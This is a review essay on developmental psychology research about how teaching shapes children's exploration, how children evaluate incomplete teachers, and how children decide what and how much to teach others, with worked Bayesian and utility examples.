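A child who keeps squeaking the toy may believe that it only squeaks, that squeaking is the best thing it does, or that squeaking is the only thing she is allowed to do with it. Shneidman and colleagues note that all three beliefs fit the mathematical model, because in each case the child assumes that the teacher has shown everything relevant. The museum experiments measured how children played, so they can't distinguish between these beliefs.

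There is some evidence that older children draw conclusions about the toy itself. Gweon and colleagues found in 2014 that children rated a teacher lower for showing one function of a toy if the toy had four, and explored the next toy she showed them more widely. Children who thought the teacher was only showing them what was allowed would have less reason to do either.

But rules matter to children too. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, a review of research on teaching, describes an experiment by Clegg and Legare in which children copied unnecessary steps more faithfully when an adult said "this is how we do it" than when she said "this is how she always does it". In *Sharing a language guides and constrains exploration and discovery in preschool children*, a study from Hungary, Zsoldos, Andrasi and colleagues (2026) found that four- and five-year-olds explored a toy more narrowly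 when they shared the teacher's language. The children may have thought that a teacher who shared their language knew more about the toy, or that they ought to use it her way.

Children seem to draw a similar conclusion when a teacher withholds approval. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020) reported in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions* that children changed their answers when someone who knew the correct answer asked a neutral follow-up question. If the child's first answer had been right, that person could have said so.

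### Replications in person and online

The main result has held up when children meet a teacher in person. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, gave 148 Hungarian preschoolers a new toy with four functions. Children tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action after a finished lesson and 6.2 after an interrupted one. Children given the finished lesson also found fewer of the other functions than children who saw no demonstration. They found fewer than the three other groups that had seen or found a function, too, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for testing two predictions.

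An online version did not reproduce the effect. In *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) had 114 children aged three to seven watch videos at home and then click on virtual toys. Each child saw one teacher demonstrate a function deliberately and another do so by accident. The children made 18% of their clicks on the demonstrated function after the deliberate demonstration and 20% after the accidental one. This small difference was statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what was expected.

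Bass and colleagues suggest several explanations. A child might wonder why someone would record an accident and then repeat it for the camera. If she decided that the accident was deliberate, she would see both videos as lessons and have no reason to treat them differently. Children may also have thought that a digital toy would do something new each time they clicked on the same spot. Play lasted at most 90 seconds, and every child saw both kinds of demonstration, unlike in the museum. Any of these explanations could be right, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. So far, the evidence that teaching narrows exploration comes from children who played with a physical toy and had an adult in the room.

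### The price of fast learning

In the first museum experiment, children knew about 1.7 of the toy's four functions after a finished lesson and 2.3 after an interrupted one, assuming that all who saw the squeak learned it. This sounds like an argument against teaching, and advocates of discovery learning have long complained that direct instruction makes children passive.

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the taught children behaved rationally. If a knowledgeable, helpful adult has shown you everything a toy does, it makes sense to stop exploring it. A teacher who was free to show all four functions would have taught the children more than any group in the experiment discovered on its own.

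Bonawitz and colleagues think that whether narrower exploration is desirable depends on the situation. Teaching helps most when the teacher knows what there is to know and the learner is unlikely to find it alone. In the American toddler study, only two of the 18 children who saw no demonstration discovered the beeper. Teaching does more harm when the teacher knows only part of the subject, has no time to cover it, or works in a field where much remains undiscovered. Even a teacher who knows all four functions of a toy can't know every new use a child might find for it.

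A teacher's ignorance should do less harm when the child can see it. Children kept exploring when the adult said she had just found the toy or had to leave. A teacher does the most harm when she appears to know everything but doesn't, because the child has no reason to doubt that the lesson is complete. On this account, she could undo much of that harm by saying that the toy may do other things she hasn't discovered.

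Teachers can also let the child explore first, as Bonawitz and colleagues suggest, or ask a question instead of giving a demonstration. *Questioning Supports Effective Transmission of Knowledge and Increased Exploratory Learning* (Yu, Landrum and colleagues, 2018) compared questions with demonstrations in a study of 180 children aged four to six. Direct instruction taught the children a toy's target function but reduced their exploration. A question from a knowledgeable teacher conveyed the function and kept them exploring, even when the child only overheard her asking someone else. The same question from a person who didn't know the toy had neither benefit.

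On the inferential social learning account, when someone who knows a toy asks about one part of it, the question hints that the part is worth trying but doesn't imply that the other parts do nothing. Someone who doesn't know the toy may just be curious. Questions seem to help with books as well. In *Pedagogical questions promote causal learning in preschoolers*, children learned more from storybooks that replaced some of the instruction with questions. No group in that study heard questions from someone seeking information, so any kind of question might have worked.

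Zsoldos and Király let children make the first discovery themselves. When a child found a function, the experimenter took the toy away, said "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and gave it back. These children spent about as much of their play on that function as children who got a demonstration (53% compared with 52%), but tried more kinds of action (5.8 compared with 4.4). Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can complement each other. The premises suggest that the children explored more because the adult had approved of the function without selecting it from everything the toy could do, which gave them less reason to think there was nothing else to find.

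Two of the conditions required children to find a function, and the researchers replaced ten children who couldn't or wouldn't. The remaining children in those conditions may have been keener explorers to begin with, which weakens the comparison.

The action a teacher demonstrates can matter as well as her words. In Sebree's undergraduate thesis, *Flexible Minds in Context* (2026), an adult showed 220 children aged three to seven how to turn on a light. She either pressed a button, as the children would expect, or waved a finger in the air. She said either "This is how my toy works" or "I wonder how this toy works". Children tried more kinds of action after the surprising wave, and the most when the adult had also wondered aloud. Her words and demonstration had more effect on children with better executive function (skills such as holding back a habitual response and switching between rules).

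## How learners judge teachers and decide when to learn from others

The children in the museum couldn't tell that their lesson about the squeaker was incomplete. But a child who already knows a toy can watch someone teach it to somebody else, compare the lesson with what she knows, and learn how much that person tends to leave out. She can use this the next time the same person shows her something new.

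Suppose a child thinks a teacher is equally likely to be thorough or careless. When a toy has several functions, a thorough teacher shows only one 10% of the time, and a careless teacher does so 90% of the time. If the child knows that a toy has four functions and sees the teacher show only one, she should be 90% sure that the teacher is careless. The teacher then shows one function of an unfamiliar toy. If the child initially thought there was a 50% chance that this toy had other functions, she should now be only 55% sure that it has none. If the teacher had shown all four functions of the first toy, the same demonstration would make her 85% sure.

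### Sins of omission

In *Sins of omission* (2014), Gweon, Pelton, Konopka and Schulz tested whether children reason this way. In the version in Gweon's doctoral thesis, 52 children aged six and seven first explored a yellow pyramid until they knew everything it did. For 24 of them, its only function was a wind-up knob, while for the other 28 it also had lights, music and a spinning globe. A puppet who "knew all about the toy" then taught Elmo, another puppet, by turning only the knob. Children rated this teacher on a 20-point scale, giving an average of 17.3 when the knob was the only function and 14.0 when the toy had others.

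That penalty is mild compared with how the same children judged a false statement: they gave only about 3 points to a puppet who called a toy rabbit a cow. Still, 58% of the children with the one-function toy rated its teacher highest of the three puppets they judged, compared with 18% of those with the four-function toy.

A second experiment tested whether children also learn differently from a teacher who has left things out. After the lesson on the pyramid, the puppet showed children the squeaker on the pipe toy from the museum study. The table shows how many seconds, on average, children spent on the squeaker in their first half-minute of play.

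| Age | Puppet had shown the pyramid's only function | Puppet had shown one of four | Puppet had shown all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six (75 children) | 20.1 | 13.4 | 17.4 |
| Five (75 children) | 17.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 |
| Four (48 children) | 17.9 | 16.8 | 13.1 |

Six-year-olds spent less time on the squeaker if the puppet had left out functions before. The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because all those children had just played with a four-function pyramid. If they had expected the next toy to resemble it, the two groups would have played the same way. The six-year-olds' four-second difference was in the predicted direction, but it was significant only on a one-tailed test. The five-year-olds' overall pattern fell just short of significance, and the four-year-olds' groups didn't differ reliably.

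The first column fits the reasoning less well. A careless teacher and a thorough one would both show the only function of a one-function toy, so children can't tell from that lesson which kind of teacher they have. Children who saw it should have trusted the puppet less than those who saw him show all four functions, and explored more. If anything, the six-year-olds explored less, though the difference wasn't significant. They had just played with a toy that did one thing, so they may have expected the next toy to do one thing too.

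### Why younger children miss the omission

Even two-year-olds draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out, yet four-year-olds don't penalize a teacher for an omission. A child can draw those conclusions just by assuming that the teacher has shown everything, but to fault the teacher, she has to think of the lesson he should have given. Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, tested whether thinking of that lesson is the hard part.

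Children watched videos of two puppets who each taught one function of a toy. One puppet's toy had only that function, so the lesson was complete, while the other's had four. Six- and seven-year-olds rated the complete lesson at 15.3 out of 20 and the incomplete one at 8.3, whichever they saw first. Among 64 four- and five-year-olds, the ratings depended on the order. Those who saw the complete lesson first gave it 17.0 and the incomplete one 10.9, but those who saw the incomplete lesson first rated the two nearly the same, with 15.4 for the incomplete lesson and 15.9 for the complete one.

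A separate group of younger children gave only 9.6 to the first puppet they saw when it misnamed familiar objects, so the younger children weren't just giving high ratings to whichever teacher came first. Eighteen children practiced by rating a puppet who named objects correctly, but they still didn't mark down the incomplete lesson that followed. But when 32 four-year-olds watched both the complete and incomplete lessons before choosing the better teacher, 72% picked the one who had shown everything.

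Gweon and Asaba conclude that young children care about completeness but have trouble thinking of the better alternative themselves. They point to a similar finding about language by David Barner and colleagues. Four-year-olds who see a picture of a sleeping cat, cow and dog accept the sentence "the cat and the cow are sleeping", but reject it if it begins with "only". In the puppet study, though, neither puppet ever showed more than one function, so the children who succeeded hadn't seen the lesson the second puppet should have given. Seeing any complete lesson seems to have been enough to make them think about completeness.

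About a third of the four- and five-year-olds in the main comparison failed a check on whether they understood the rating scale. The results above leave them out, but the pattern was the same when Gweon and Asaba included them.

### What the teacher knew, and what was worth knowing

Not every omission is the teacher's fault. In MIT News' *The whole truth*, the psychologist Melissa Koenig asked whether children can distinguish a teacher who doesn't know something from one who means to mislead. In 2015, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, modelled how a fair judge would allow for a teacher's ignorance, and compared the model with adults' ratings. The probability that a teacher who knows the functions *f* will demonstrate the set *d* is

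$$P(d\mid f,\alpha)\propto e^{\alpha U(d)-C(d)}$$

Here *U*(*d*) is the total value to the learner of the functions shown, and *C*(*d*) is the number of demonstrations. The parameter α again measures how much the teacher cares about the learner. A teacher with α = 0 cares only about saving effort. The judge knows *f*, sees *d*, and uses Bayes's rule to infer α. Unlike the 2014 teaching equations, this model includes effort and lets some facts be worth more than others.

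Suppose a teacher knows that a gadget can report the weather, which is worth 3 to the learner, and can beep, which is worth 1. She can demonstrate both functions, one or neither, and each demonstration subtracts 1 from her utility. A teacher with α at 0 would show only the beep 20% of the time and only the weather report 20% of the time. With α at 1, she would show only the beep 6% of the time and only the weather report 44% of the time. Leaving out the weather report therefore counts against a teacher, while leaving out the beep counts slightly in her favour. If she had known only about the beep, someone judging her couldn't blame her for leaving out the weather report.

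The experiment used a cartoon gadget that could tell the time, report the weather, say hello and beep. A teacher discovered one, two or all four functions and then taught some or all of them. Across 15 versions of the story, 1,024 adults rated his teaching. They gave higher ratings when he taught more functions or more useful ones, and lower ratings when he had known more. When he taught two functions, their usefulness affected his rating if he had known all four, but not if he had known only those two. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings across the 15 versions, after the researchers had fitted two of its parameters to those ratings.

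People only partly allowed for a teacher's ignorance. A teacher who taught everything he knew still got a lower rating if he knew one function instead of two. Participants rated him before and after answering questions about his knowledge and intentions. When he had known and taught only one function, the second rating was 0.77 points higher on a seven-point scale. Bass and colleagues say that people spontaneously take a teacher's knowledge into account, but this increase suggests that many didn't fully do so until the questions reminded them.

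A 2022 journal article developed this work and extended it to children. Bass and colleagues (2025) cite it as evidence that children expect teachers to put the more useful information first.

### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

A teacher can know a subject perfectly and still teach badly because she misjudges what the learner knows or can do. A learner who knows which way the teacher is mistaken can correct for it. If a tennis coach thinks you are much better than you are, the drill she calls "just right" will probably be too hard.

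Bass, Mahaffey and Bonawitz (2021), in *Do You Know What I Know?*, tested this over Zoom with 60 children aged six to eight. Each child played two sets of a picture-matching game, rigged so that every child finished the easy set and made no matches in the hard one. A "Teacher", actually a recording, then appeared to see the results. For a third of the children, the results were correct. For the others, the experimenter pretended to make a mistake that marked either both sets or neither as finished. The Teacher supposedly couldn't hear the children, so they couldn't correct her.

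She then offered three new games, worth 3, 4 and 5 points per match. She thought the first might not be hard enough for the child, the second was just right and the third was much too hard. A child who multiplies the points by her chance of success should choose the hardest game over the middle one only if her chance in the hardest is more than four fifths of her chance in the middle one. The child should choose the easiest game over the middle one if her chance in the middle one is less than three quarters of her chance in the easiest.

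When the Teacher had seen the correct result, 16 of 20 children chose the "just right" game. When she had underestimated them, 11 of 20 chose the game she thought was much too hard. When she had overestimated them, 10 chose "just right" and 9 chose the easiest. When the researchers scored first and second choices together, overestimated children chose significantly easier games than either of the other groups, but underestimated and correctly judged children didn't differ significantly. The evidence that children aim lower when a teacher overrates them is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that they aim higher when she underrates them.

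The researchers controlled for the possibility that these children trusted a teacher less after she got something wrong. They had her name two unfamiliar objects beforehand, and varied her success so that she was right on one of three judgments in every group. A general loss of trust also wouldn't explain why the children's choices moved in opposite directions depending on which mistake she made.

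A teacher may also recite a script without considering the learner. Bass and colleagues tested whether children notice this in the same 2025 study whose online toy task failed to reproduce the museum result. Children watched videos in which one teacher gave three students identical advice about their drawings, such as "Make sure to color inside the lines", and another gave each student different advice. Of 178 children aged three to seven, 74% picked the repetitive teacher as the one who "was not really thinking carefully", and 70% preferred to learn from the other teacher.

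Children with better theory of mind were more likely to identify the repetitive teacher, even after the researchers controlled for age. With the same control, theory of mind didn't reliably predict which teacher they wanted to learn from. The children never saw the drawings, so they were relying on repetition as a cue, which can mislead. If all three students had coloured outside the lines, the repeated advice would have been right. Some children may also have preferred the second teacher just because varied advice is more interesting.

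### Whether to watch anyone at all

All these children already had a teacher. Outside a lesson, people first have to decide whether anyone is worth watching. Following a crowd to a famous Italian restaurant is little use if you want Asian food, and following a friend who knows the best noodle bar in town won't get you there unless she is hungry.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, studied this decision with a treasure hunt on a grid. Coloured barriers block some of the chests, and a player needs an amulet of the same colour to pass. One of several wizards has it, but the player doesn't know which. A computer-controlled character does know, and is heading for a chest that may or may not be the player's. On each turn, the player either takes a step or stays still and watches the other character take one.

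In the fuller version of the model, which Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) set out in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, the expected cost of watching is

$$Q_{\text{watch}}=\sum_i p_i\,(c\,T_i+C_i)$$

Each *i* is a guess about where the other character is going and what it believes about the amulet, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of that guess given the character's moves so far. If the guess is right, *T<sub>i</sub>* is the number of steps the player would have to watch before learning either which wizard to visit or that this character won't reveal it. Each step of watching costs *c*, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of finishing the hunt afterwards. The player watches if the total is lower than the cost of setting off now. After each step she revises the probabilities by inverse planning, as in Baker and colleagues' work, and decides again.

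In the 2026 game, players lost 3 points for each step they moved, 5 for talking to a wizard and 1 for each step of watching. Suppose two wizards stand four steps to the player's left and right, with the chest four steps ahead. A player who visits the correct wizard and then the chest loses 41 points, while one who visits both wizards loses 70. If six steps of watching would identify the correct wizard, the total is 47. Even if there is a 50% chance that those six steps reveal nothing useful, the average is 61.5, so watching is still worthwhile. If both wizards are instead directly on the way to the chest, knowing which one to ask saves only one 5-point conversation, which is less than the 6 points lost by watching.

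People were sensitive to these differences. In the 2025 experiment, which recruited 222 adults, the model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average number of steps people watched on each map. On one map, players watched for an average of 2.9 steps because an early turn by the other character revealed the right wizard. When the researchers added two more wizards, the same turn became ambiguous and players watched for an average of 7.0 steps. Most players didn't watch at all when they stood close to the wizards and could easily ask them.

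The 2026 paper reported four new experiments with 321 adults. Ying and colleagues set the model's parameters in advance and didn't adjust them to fit people's choices. Its predictions correlated with those choices at 0.90 to 0.95. On a stricter measure, which also penalizes a model for consistently predicting too much or too little watching, the full model scored 0.89 out of 1. The researchers also tested three simpler versions, none of which scored above 0.21 on this measure. One inferred the other character's goals but ignored costs, and it predicted too much watching. Another weighed costs without inferring goals, and the third did neither.

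The fourth experiment tested whether people reason this way or simply watch whoever knows most. Players could watch an expert or a novice, who had to go from wizard to wizard until it found the amulet. The game didn't show whether a wizard had handed it over, so players had to infer that from where the novice went next. When the map had few wizards and the novice was close to one of them, people mostly watched the novice, because its next few moves would show where the amulet was. When the map had many wizards, one visit ruled out very little, and people switched to the expert.

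People watched more than the model predicted in all four experiments. It was common for them to look occasionally at the character that, under the model, they had no reason to watch. Ying and colleagues suggest that they did this out of curiosity or caution. The gap is more striking because the model should already lean towards watching. It assumes that a player who goes alone will have to visit every remaining wizard, when in practice she may be lucky with the first.

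The comparison with incomplete versions of the model is also weaker than the scores suggest. The two versions that didn't infer goals generally kept watching until the other character reached a wizard. A better rule might be to stop as soon as the character turns decisively towards one, but the researchers didn't test any rule like that. Their results show that people take account of both goals and costs, but well-chosen shortcuts might come closer to the full model than the incomplete versions did.

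### Groups whose members can't see each other's rewards

People can copy successful people only if they can see who is successful, and often they can't. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022) studied groups in which people couldn't see each other's success.

Players steered figures around a virtual field and earned points only while inside a hidden, slowly drifting circle. They could see each other's positions and movements, but not who was scoring. A player who finds the circle has a reason to stop, and a player outside it should keep searching. Suppose people stop 90% of the time when they are scoring and 1% of the time when they aren't, and that a given player has a 15% chance of being in the circle. If that player stops, the others can raise their estimate of the chance that she is scoring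 from 15% to 94%, even if she isn't signalling to anyone.

Hawkins and colleagues first simulated groups that used different strategies. Players who ignored each other spent about 15% of their time in the circle, however large the group. Players who copied someone at random or headed for the middle of the group stayed below 20% in groups of up to six. Players who inferred who was scoring and moved toward them passed 20% in groups of three. The researchers then had 682 people play the game, alone or in groups of up to six. Average scores in the second half of the game rose with group size, and only the inference model predicted a rise that large. A third experiment extended the findings to a more complex pattern of rewards.

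A player who followed the rule "go where people have stopped" would move much like one who reasoned about rewards. Hawkins and colleagues reply that nobody had played this game before, so it isn't clear why people would already have that rule. Also, stopping is a good sign of success only in some environments. If rewards were spread widely across the field, successful players might have no reason to stop, and someone who relied on the rule would follow the wrong people.

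## How children decide what to teach

A child who gives a low rating to an incomplete lesson is judging someone else's choice of what to show. To choose well herself, she has to predict what a learner will conclude from each thing she could show. She has to consider what the learner already believes as well as what the learner has seen, because people who start with different beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

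Children may be slow to grasp that other people draw inferences. *Changing minds* (Magid, Yan and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1987 study by Sodian and Wimmer in which four- and six-year-olds both knew that a marble drawn from a bag of blue marbles must be blue. Only the six-year-olds realized that another person who knew what was in the bag would work this out too.

### The frog and the duck box

Magid and colleagues tested whether children aged four and a half to six can follow someone else's reasoning. One box held 45 rubber ducks and 15 ping-pong balls, and another held the reverse. A frog puppet who liked ducks learned where the box with more ducks was and that the boxes could move, then left. The experimenter covered the fronts of the boxes and either swapped the boxes or put them back in their original places.

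When the frog returned, he and the child watched the experimenter take ducks out of the duck box. She either drew them without looking or peered in and picked them out. She then asked the child where the frog now thought the duck box was.

If the experimenter draws without looking, three ducks in a row are about 31 times as likely to come from the duck box as from the ball box, and five in a row are about 400 times as likely, based on the visible contents of the boxes. A frog who thought the duck box was somewhere else therefore has good reason to change his mind. If the experimenter picks out the ducks on purpose, she can get three from either box, so the frog has no reason to change his mind.

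| Where the ducks came from | How the experimenter took them | Children who said the frog would name the new place |
|---|---|---|
| New place | Five, without looking | 77% |
| New place | Three, without looking | 63% |
| New place | Three, picked out | 13% |
| Old place | Three, without looking | 3% |
| Old place | Three, picked out | 27% |

The children knew all along where the duck box was. If they had assumed that the frog knew too, most would have named the new place whenever the boxes had been swapped, including when she picked the ducks out. If they had expected him to stick to his old belief, they would never have named the new place. Magid and colleagues compared their model of a frog who learns rationally with five alternatives, including these two and guessing. The data favoured their model over each alternative by at least 26 to one.

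The 63% for three ducks is not significantly different from chance, and the results for three and five ducks are not significantly different from each other. The table leaves out 56 of the 206 children tested because they lost track of the boxes or of what the frog believed, but the main pattern held when Magid and colleagues included them.

The experimenter pretended that someone on the phone had asked her for ducks. She wasn't trying to teach the frog anything, and the child only watched. So the study shows that children of this age can predict what someone else will conclude from evidence, but not whether they use that ability when they choose the evidence themselves.

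### Three buttons out of twenty

Gweon, Shafto and Schulz (2018) gave children that choice in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*. They built four toys that differed only in colour. Each had 20 identical buttons, three that played music and 17 that did nothing. Eighty children aged four to six pressed every button on all four toys and marked the working ones with magnets.

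Half of the children explored three of the toys while the puppet Elmo watched, and they told him each time how many buttons worked. The other half met Elmo only when they had finished. Elmo had never seen the green toy, and the experimenter then asked every child to show him how it worked. She said that he didn't understand English, so the children couldn't just tell him, and she walked out of sight.

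Buttons on toys nearly always do something, so if Elmo has never seen these toys before and sees three buttons play music, he'll probably conclude that the other 17 do too. The child can prevent that mistake by pressing all 20, which shows him that most do nothing. If he has already seen three such toys with three working buttons each, he'll expect the same of the green toy and only needs to find out which three work. Pressing those three is then enough, and pressing the other 17 would take time only to confirm what he already expects.

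| | Elmo had seen similar toys | Elmo had seen none |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 5–6 who pressed all 20 buttons | 25% | 70% |
| Children aged 4 who pressed all 20 buttons | 40% | 40% |
| Average buttons pressed, ages 5–6 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| Average buttons pressed, age 4 | 10.1 | 12.3 |

The older children adjusted their lesson to what Elmo knew. If anything, the 70% is too low, because two more children in that group pressed 19 buttons and seem to have skipped one by accident. The four-year-olds seem to have understood the task, but they didn't adjust their lesson. Of the 40, 17 pressed only the three working buttons and 16 pressed all 20, but their choice didn't depend on what Elmo knew.

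In the museum, children who saw only the squeak concluded that the rest of the toy did nothing. Here, Elmo might wrongly conclude the opposite. Gweon and colleagues explain the difference by what the learner believes beforehand. A squeak hidden in a tube gives a child no reason to expect a light somewhere else, whereas three working buttons out of 20 identical ones suggest that the rest work too. A teacher would mislead Elmo if she always assumed that learners treat what she leaves out as absent.

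Children could also have produced these results by following a simpler rule of showing less to someone who had been in the room longer, since Elmo knew about the toys whenever he had been there for a while.

### Teachers who show too much

The same paper includes an experiment on whether children mind a teacher who shows more than the learner needs. Another 184 children, aged four to seven, watched two toymaker puppets teach Bert and Ernie about the toys. One toymaker pressed only the three working buttons and the other pressed all 20. In one condition, Bert and Ernie had already watched the child explore two similar toys, and in the other they hadn't. The experimenter then pointed to a cabinet full of such toys and asked which toymaker the child would rather learn from.

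When the learners already knew that few buttons worked, 62% of children chose the toymaker who had pressed three. When the learners knew nothing, 62% chose the one who had pressed all 20. Among children aged five and over, 67% chose the one who had pressed three in the first case and 38% in the second. For four-year-olds the figures were 45% and 38%, which isn't a reliable difference. But the age groups didn't differ significantly in this experiment, and the analysis excluded 28% of the four-year-olds because they had failed the memory questions. The evidence that something changes at about five comes mainly from the lessons children gave to Elmo.

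Children in both conditions knew that only three buttons worked, so if they had thought only about their own time, they would have wanted the quicker toymaker either way. Many therefore seem to have judged the toymakers by what Bert and Ernie needed to see. But more than a third chose the quicker one even after he had given a newcomer a misleading lesson. Gweon and colleagues suggest that some forgot that the newcomer didn't know what they knew, and that others were impatient with 20 button presses.

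### Adding up costs and rewards

The belief-based equations for teaching can't explain why anyone would stop after pressing three buttons. Each extra press makes Elmo a little more certain of the truth, so a teacher who cared only about Elmo's beliefs should press all 20.

Gweon and colleagues argue that a sensible teacher considers the utility of the information, meaning its value minus what it costs to convey and take in. In general terms, the teacher should choose the guidance *d* with the highest value of

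$$V(d)=R_L(d)-C_L(d)-C_T(d)$$

*R<sub>L</sub>* is the learner's expected reward after receiving the guidance, and *C<sub>L</sub>* is the learner's expected cost of following the lesson and finding out whatever it leaves out. Together they make up the learner's expected utility. *C<sub>T</sub>* is the cost to the teacher. A teacher who follows this rule does the calculation from Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' naive utility calculus on the learner's behalf.

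To apply the rule to the buttons with made-up numbers, suppose that knowing how the toy works is worth 10 points to Elmo, and that each press subtracts 0.2 points for the time it takes him and the child. If she presses all 20 buttons, he's certain to learn the truth, so the total is 10 − 4 = 6 points whatever he knew before. If she presses three and he is new to these toys, he might have a 10% chance of reaching the right conclusion, for a total of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points. If he already knows that few buttons work, three presses might give him a 95% chance, for a total of 9.5 − 0.6 = 8.9 points. Under the rule, she should press all 20 for the newcomer and three for the learner who knows the toys. If time didn't count, pressing all 20 would score higher than pressing three for both learners, by 10 to 1 for the newcomer and 10 to 9.5 for the other.

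This way of counting also defines too much information: a lesson shows too much when the extra content isn't worth the extra time and effort it takes. A lesson can also show so little that the learner doesn't gain enough to justify the time. The same reasoning may explain why people put up with redundant speech, since someone who asks for "the fresh apple" when there's only one apple has added just one unnecessary word. Gweon and colleagues therefore expect children to like complete information better when it takes little time and effort, for example if the toymaker could just say that none of the other buttons work.

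The button study doesn't show whose time the children were considering, because a child who presses three buttons saves both Elmo's time and her own.

### Which toy to teach

Sophie Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon asked children what to teach, instead of how much to show. They first reported the work in a 2016 conference paper, *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, which described how they varied what each toy offered the learner. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the full study, with children aged five to seven, in 2019.

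Each child explored two toys and then heard that a friend would need help with them later. The child could teach the friend only one. According to Stanford News' *Young children have intuitions of great teachers, Stanford researchers find* (2019), the researchers already knew that children found an orb with coloured lights more interesting than a toy that played music. They made a toy harder to work out by adding buttons or by requiring a particular combination. Across six conditions, the two toys differed in interest, difficulty, or both.

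Kane describes one of these pairs in *Professor Hyowon Gweon on 'Curious, Cooperative and Communicative'*. The first toy was a plain box with one button that played music, and the second had several buttons that could make something light up and spin. The friend would have to explore whichever toy the child didn't teach. More children chose to teach the second toy, as the researchers' model predicted. The model assumed that a child would try to maximize the friend's expected gain minus the friend's expected effort.

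In a pair like that, one toy was both more fun and more difficult, so a child could have chosen it for either reason alone. Other conditions separated the two by matching the toys on how exciting they were or on how hard they were. Children who always taught the most exciting toy would have no preference in the first case, and those who always taught the hardest would have none in the second. Bridgers told Stanford News that children favoured "both the harder toy and the cooler toy", so neither rule explains their choices on its own.

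### A worked example

Suppose toy A is worth 10 points to a friend and takes 2 points of effort to figure out, while toy B is worth 8 and takes 7. A lesson removes that effort, and both toys are equally easy to teach.

If the child teaches A, the friend gets 10 from it and then figures out B for a net gain of 8 − 7 = 1, for a total of 11. If the child teaches B, the friend gets 8 from it and then figures out A for a net gain of 10 − 2 = 8, for a total of 16. The child should therefore teach B, even though A is the more rewarding toy. The friend ends up with both toys either way, but teaching B saves 7 in effort, while teaching A saves only 2.

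That changes if the friend might give up.

| What the friend does with a toy nobody has taught | Total if the child teaches A | Total if the child teaches B |
|---|---|---|
| Always figures it out | 11 | 16 |
| Figures out A, but gives up on B at once | 10 | 16 |
| Gives up on either toy at once | 10 | 8 |
| Spends the full effort on either toy and fails | 3 | 6 |

If the friend would give up only on the hard toy, the case for teaching B gets slightly stronger. If she would give up on both without trying, she will enjoy only the toy she is taught, so the child should teach A. When she is equally likely to give up at once on either toy, A is the better choice if her chance of persisting is below two in seven (about 29%). But if she would keep trying to the end and still fail, teaching B is best again because it spares her more wasted effort.

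A friend who knew what the toys were worth would never give up on B, because figuring it out still leaves her a point ahead. But someone who has never seen a toy light up doesn't know what she would miss by giving up.

This may be why the children in the experiment cared about how exciting a toy was as well as how hard it was. If they had been sure the friend would get the other toy to work, the rewards would have cancelled out, as they do in the first row of the table. Preferring to teach the more exciting of two equally hard toys makes sense if the friend might never figure out the other one.

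The teacher's own effort can also change which toy is better to teach. If the friend always figures out the other toy, teaching B is better by 5 points, so a teacher following the rule would choose A if teaching B took over 5 points' more effort than teaching A.

### When difficulty is worth having

Most children in the study taught the harder toy, but two of the older children taught the easier one and left the harder one for the friend. When the experimenters asked why, they said they wanted to give the friend the chance to figure out something challenging.

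The rule can explain this if solving the puzzle is a reward. If figuring out toy B were fun enough to be worth 6 points, leaving it to the friend would give her 17 points, compared with 16 if the child taught it. But the rule doesn't predict when effort will be fun, which Gweon told Stanford News is "something we cannot fully explain yet". Until someone can, researchers could explain almost any choice of toy afterwards by assuming that the learner would have enjoyed or hated the effort. The rule makes firm predictions only when researchers measure effort and reward beforehand, as Bridgers and colleagues did with their toys.

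Children seem to understand that adults may choose difficult tasks for them on purpose. *Children Understand How Adults' Achievement Goals Drive Actions* (2026) found that children expect an adult who wants them to learn to pick a harder task for them than an adult who wants them to perform well would. With age, they increasingly expect the adult who wants them to learn to choose something just beyond what they can already do.

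### Different learners and different goals

The value of a lesson depends on the learner. A friend who owns something similar to toy B might figure it out with 1 point of effort, so the child should teach her toy A. A friend who only wants to hear the music doesn't need to know which buttons don't work.

Gweon and Schulz (2019), in *From Exploration to Instruction*, found that children tailor their demonstrations to an observer's goals and competence. According to a summary by Gweon and colleagues, children aged four to six adjusted how much they showed and what they showed when they had explicit information about the learner, and they got better with age at putting the information in a helpful order. The four-year-olds' failure with Elmo therefore seems less like an inability to adapt a lesson, because nobody told them what Elmo would expect of the green toy and they had to infer it from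 what he had watched.

There's also evidence that children choose examples to produce a particular belief. *Controlling the message* (Rhodes, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2015) used a toy that any block would turn on. Three- to six-year-olds picked two blocks to show a puppet, either to teach her how the toy really worked or to trick her into thinking that only red blocks worked. The best pair was chosen by 20 of the 32 children who were teaching, some of whom had a different rule to teach, and by 18 of the 32 who were trying to deceive. Random picks would have succeeded at most a third of the time.

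The deceivers are the more interesting group because a child who just shows what she knows, or whatever she finds most striking about the toy, could teach well by luck, but doing so wouldn't help her plant a particular false belief. Many of the deceivers were also younger than the children who succeeded with Elmo, though their task was simpler. The experimenter told them which belief to aim for, and they didn't have to consider whether showing more was worthwhile.

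### Practice at teaching and theory of mind

If teaching depends on predicting what a learner will think, children with better theory of mind should teach better. Earlier studies linked theory of mind to how children teach, but measured teaching by features such as how long the lesson lasted or how many strategies the child used. In *I know what you need to know*, Bass, Bonawitz and colleagues instead measured whether the child's examples were enough for the learner to reach the right answer.

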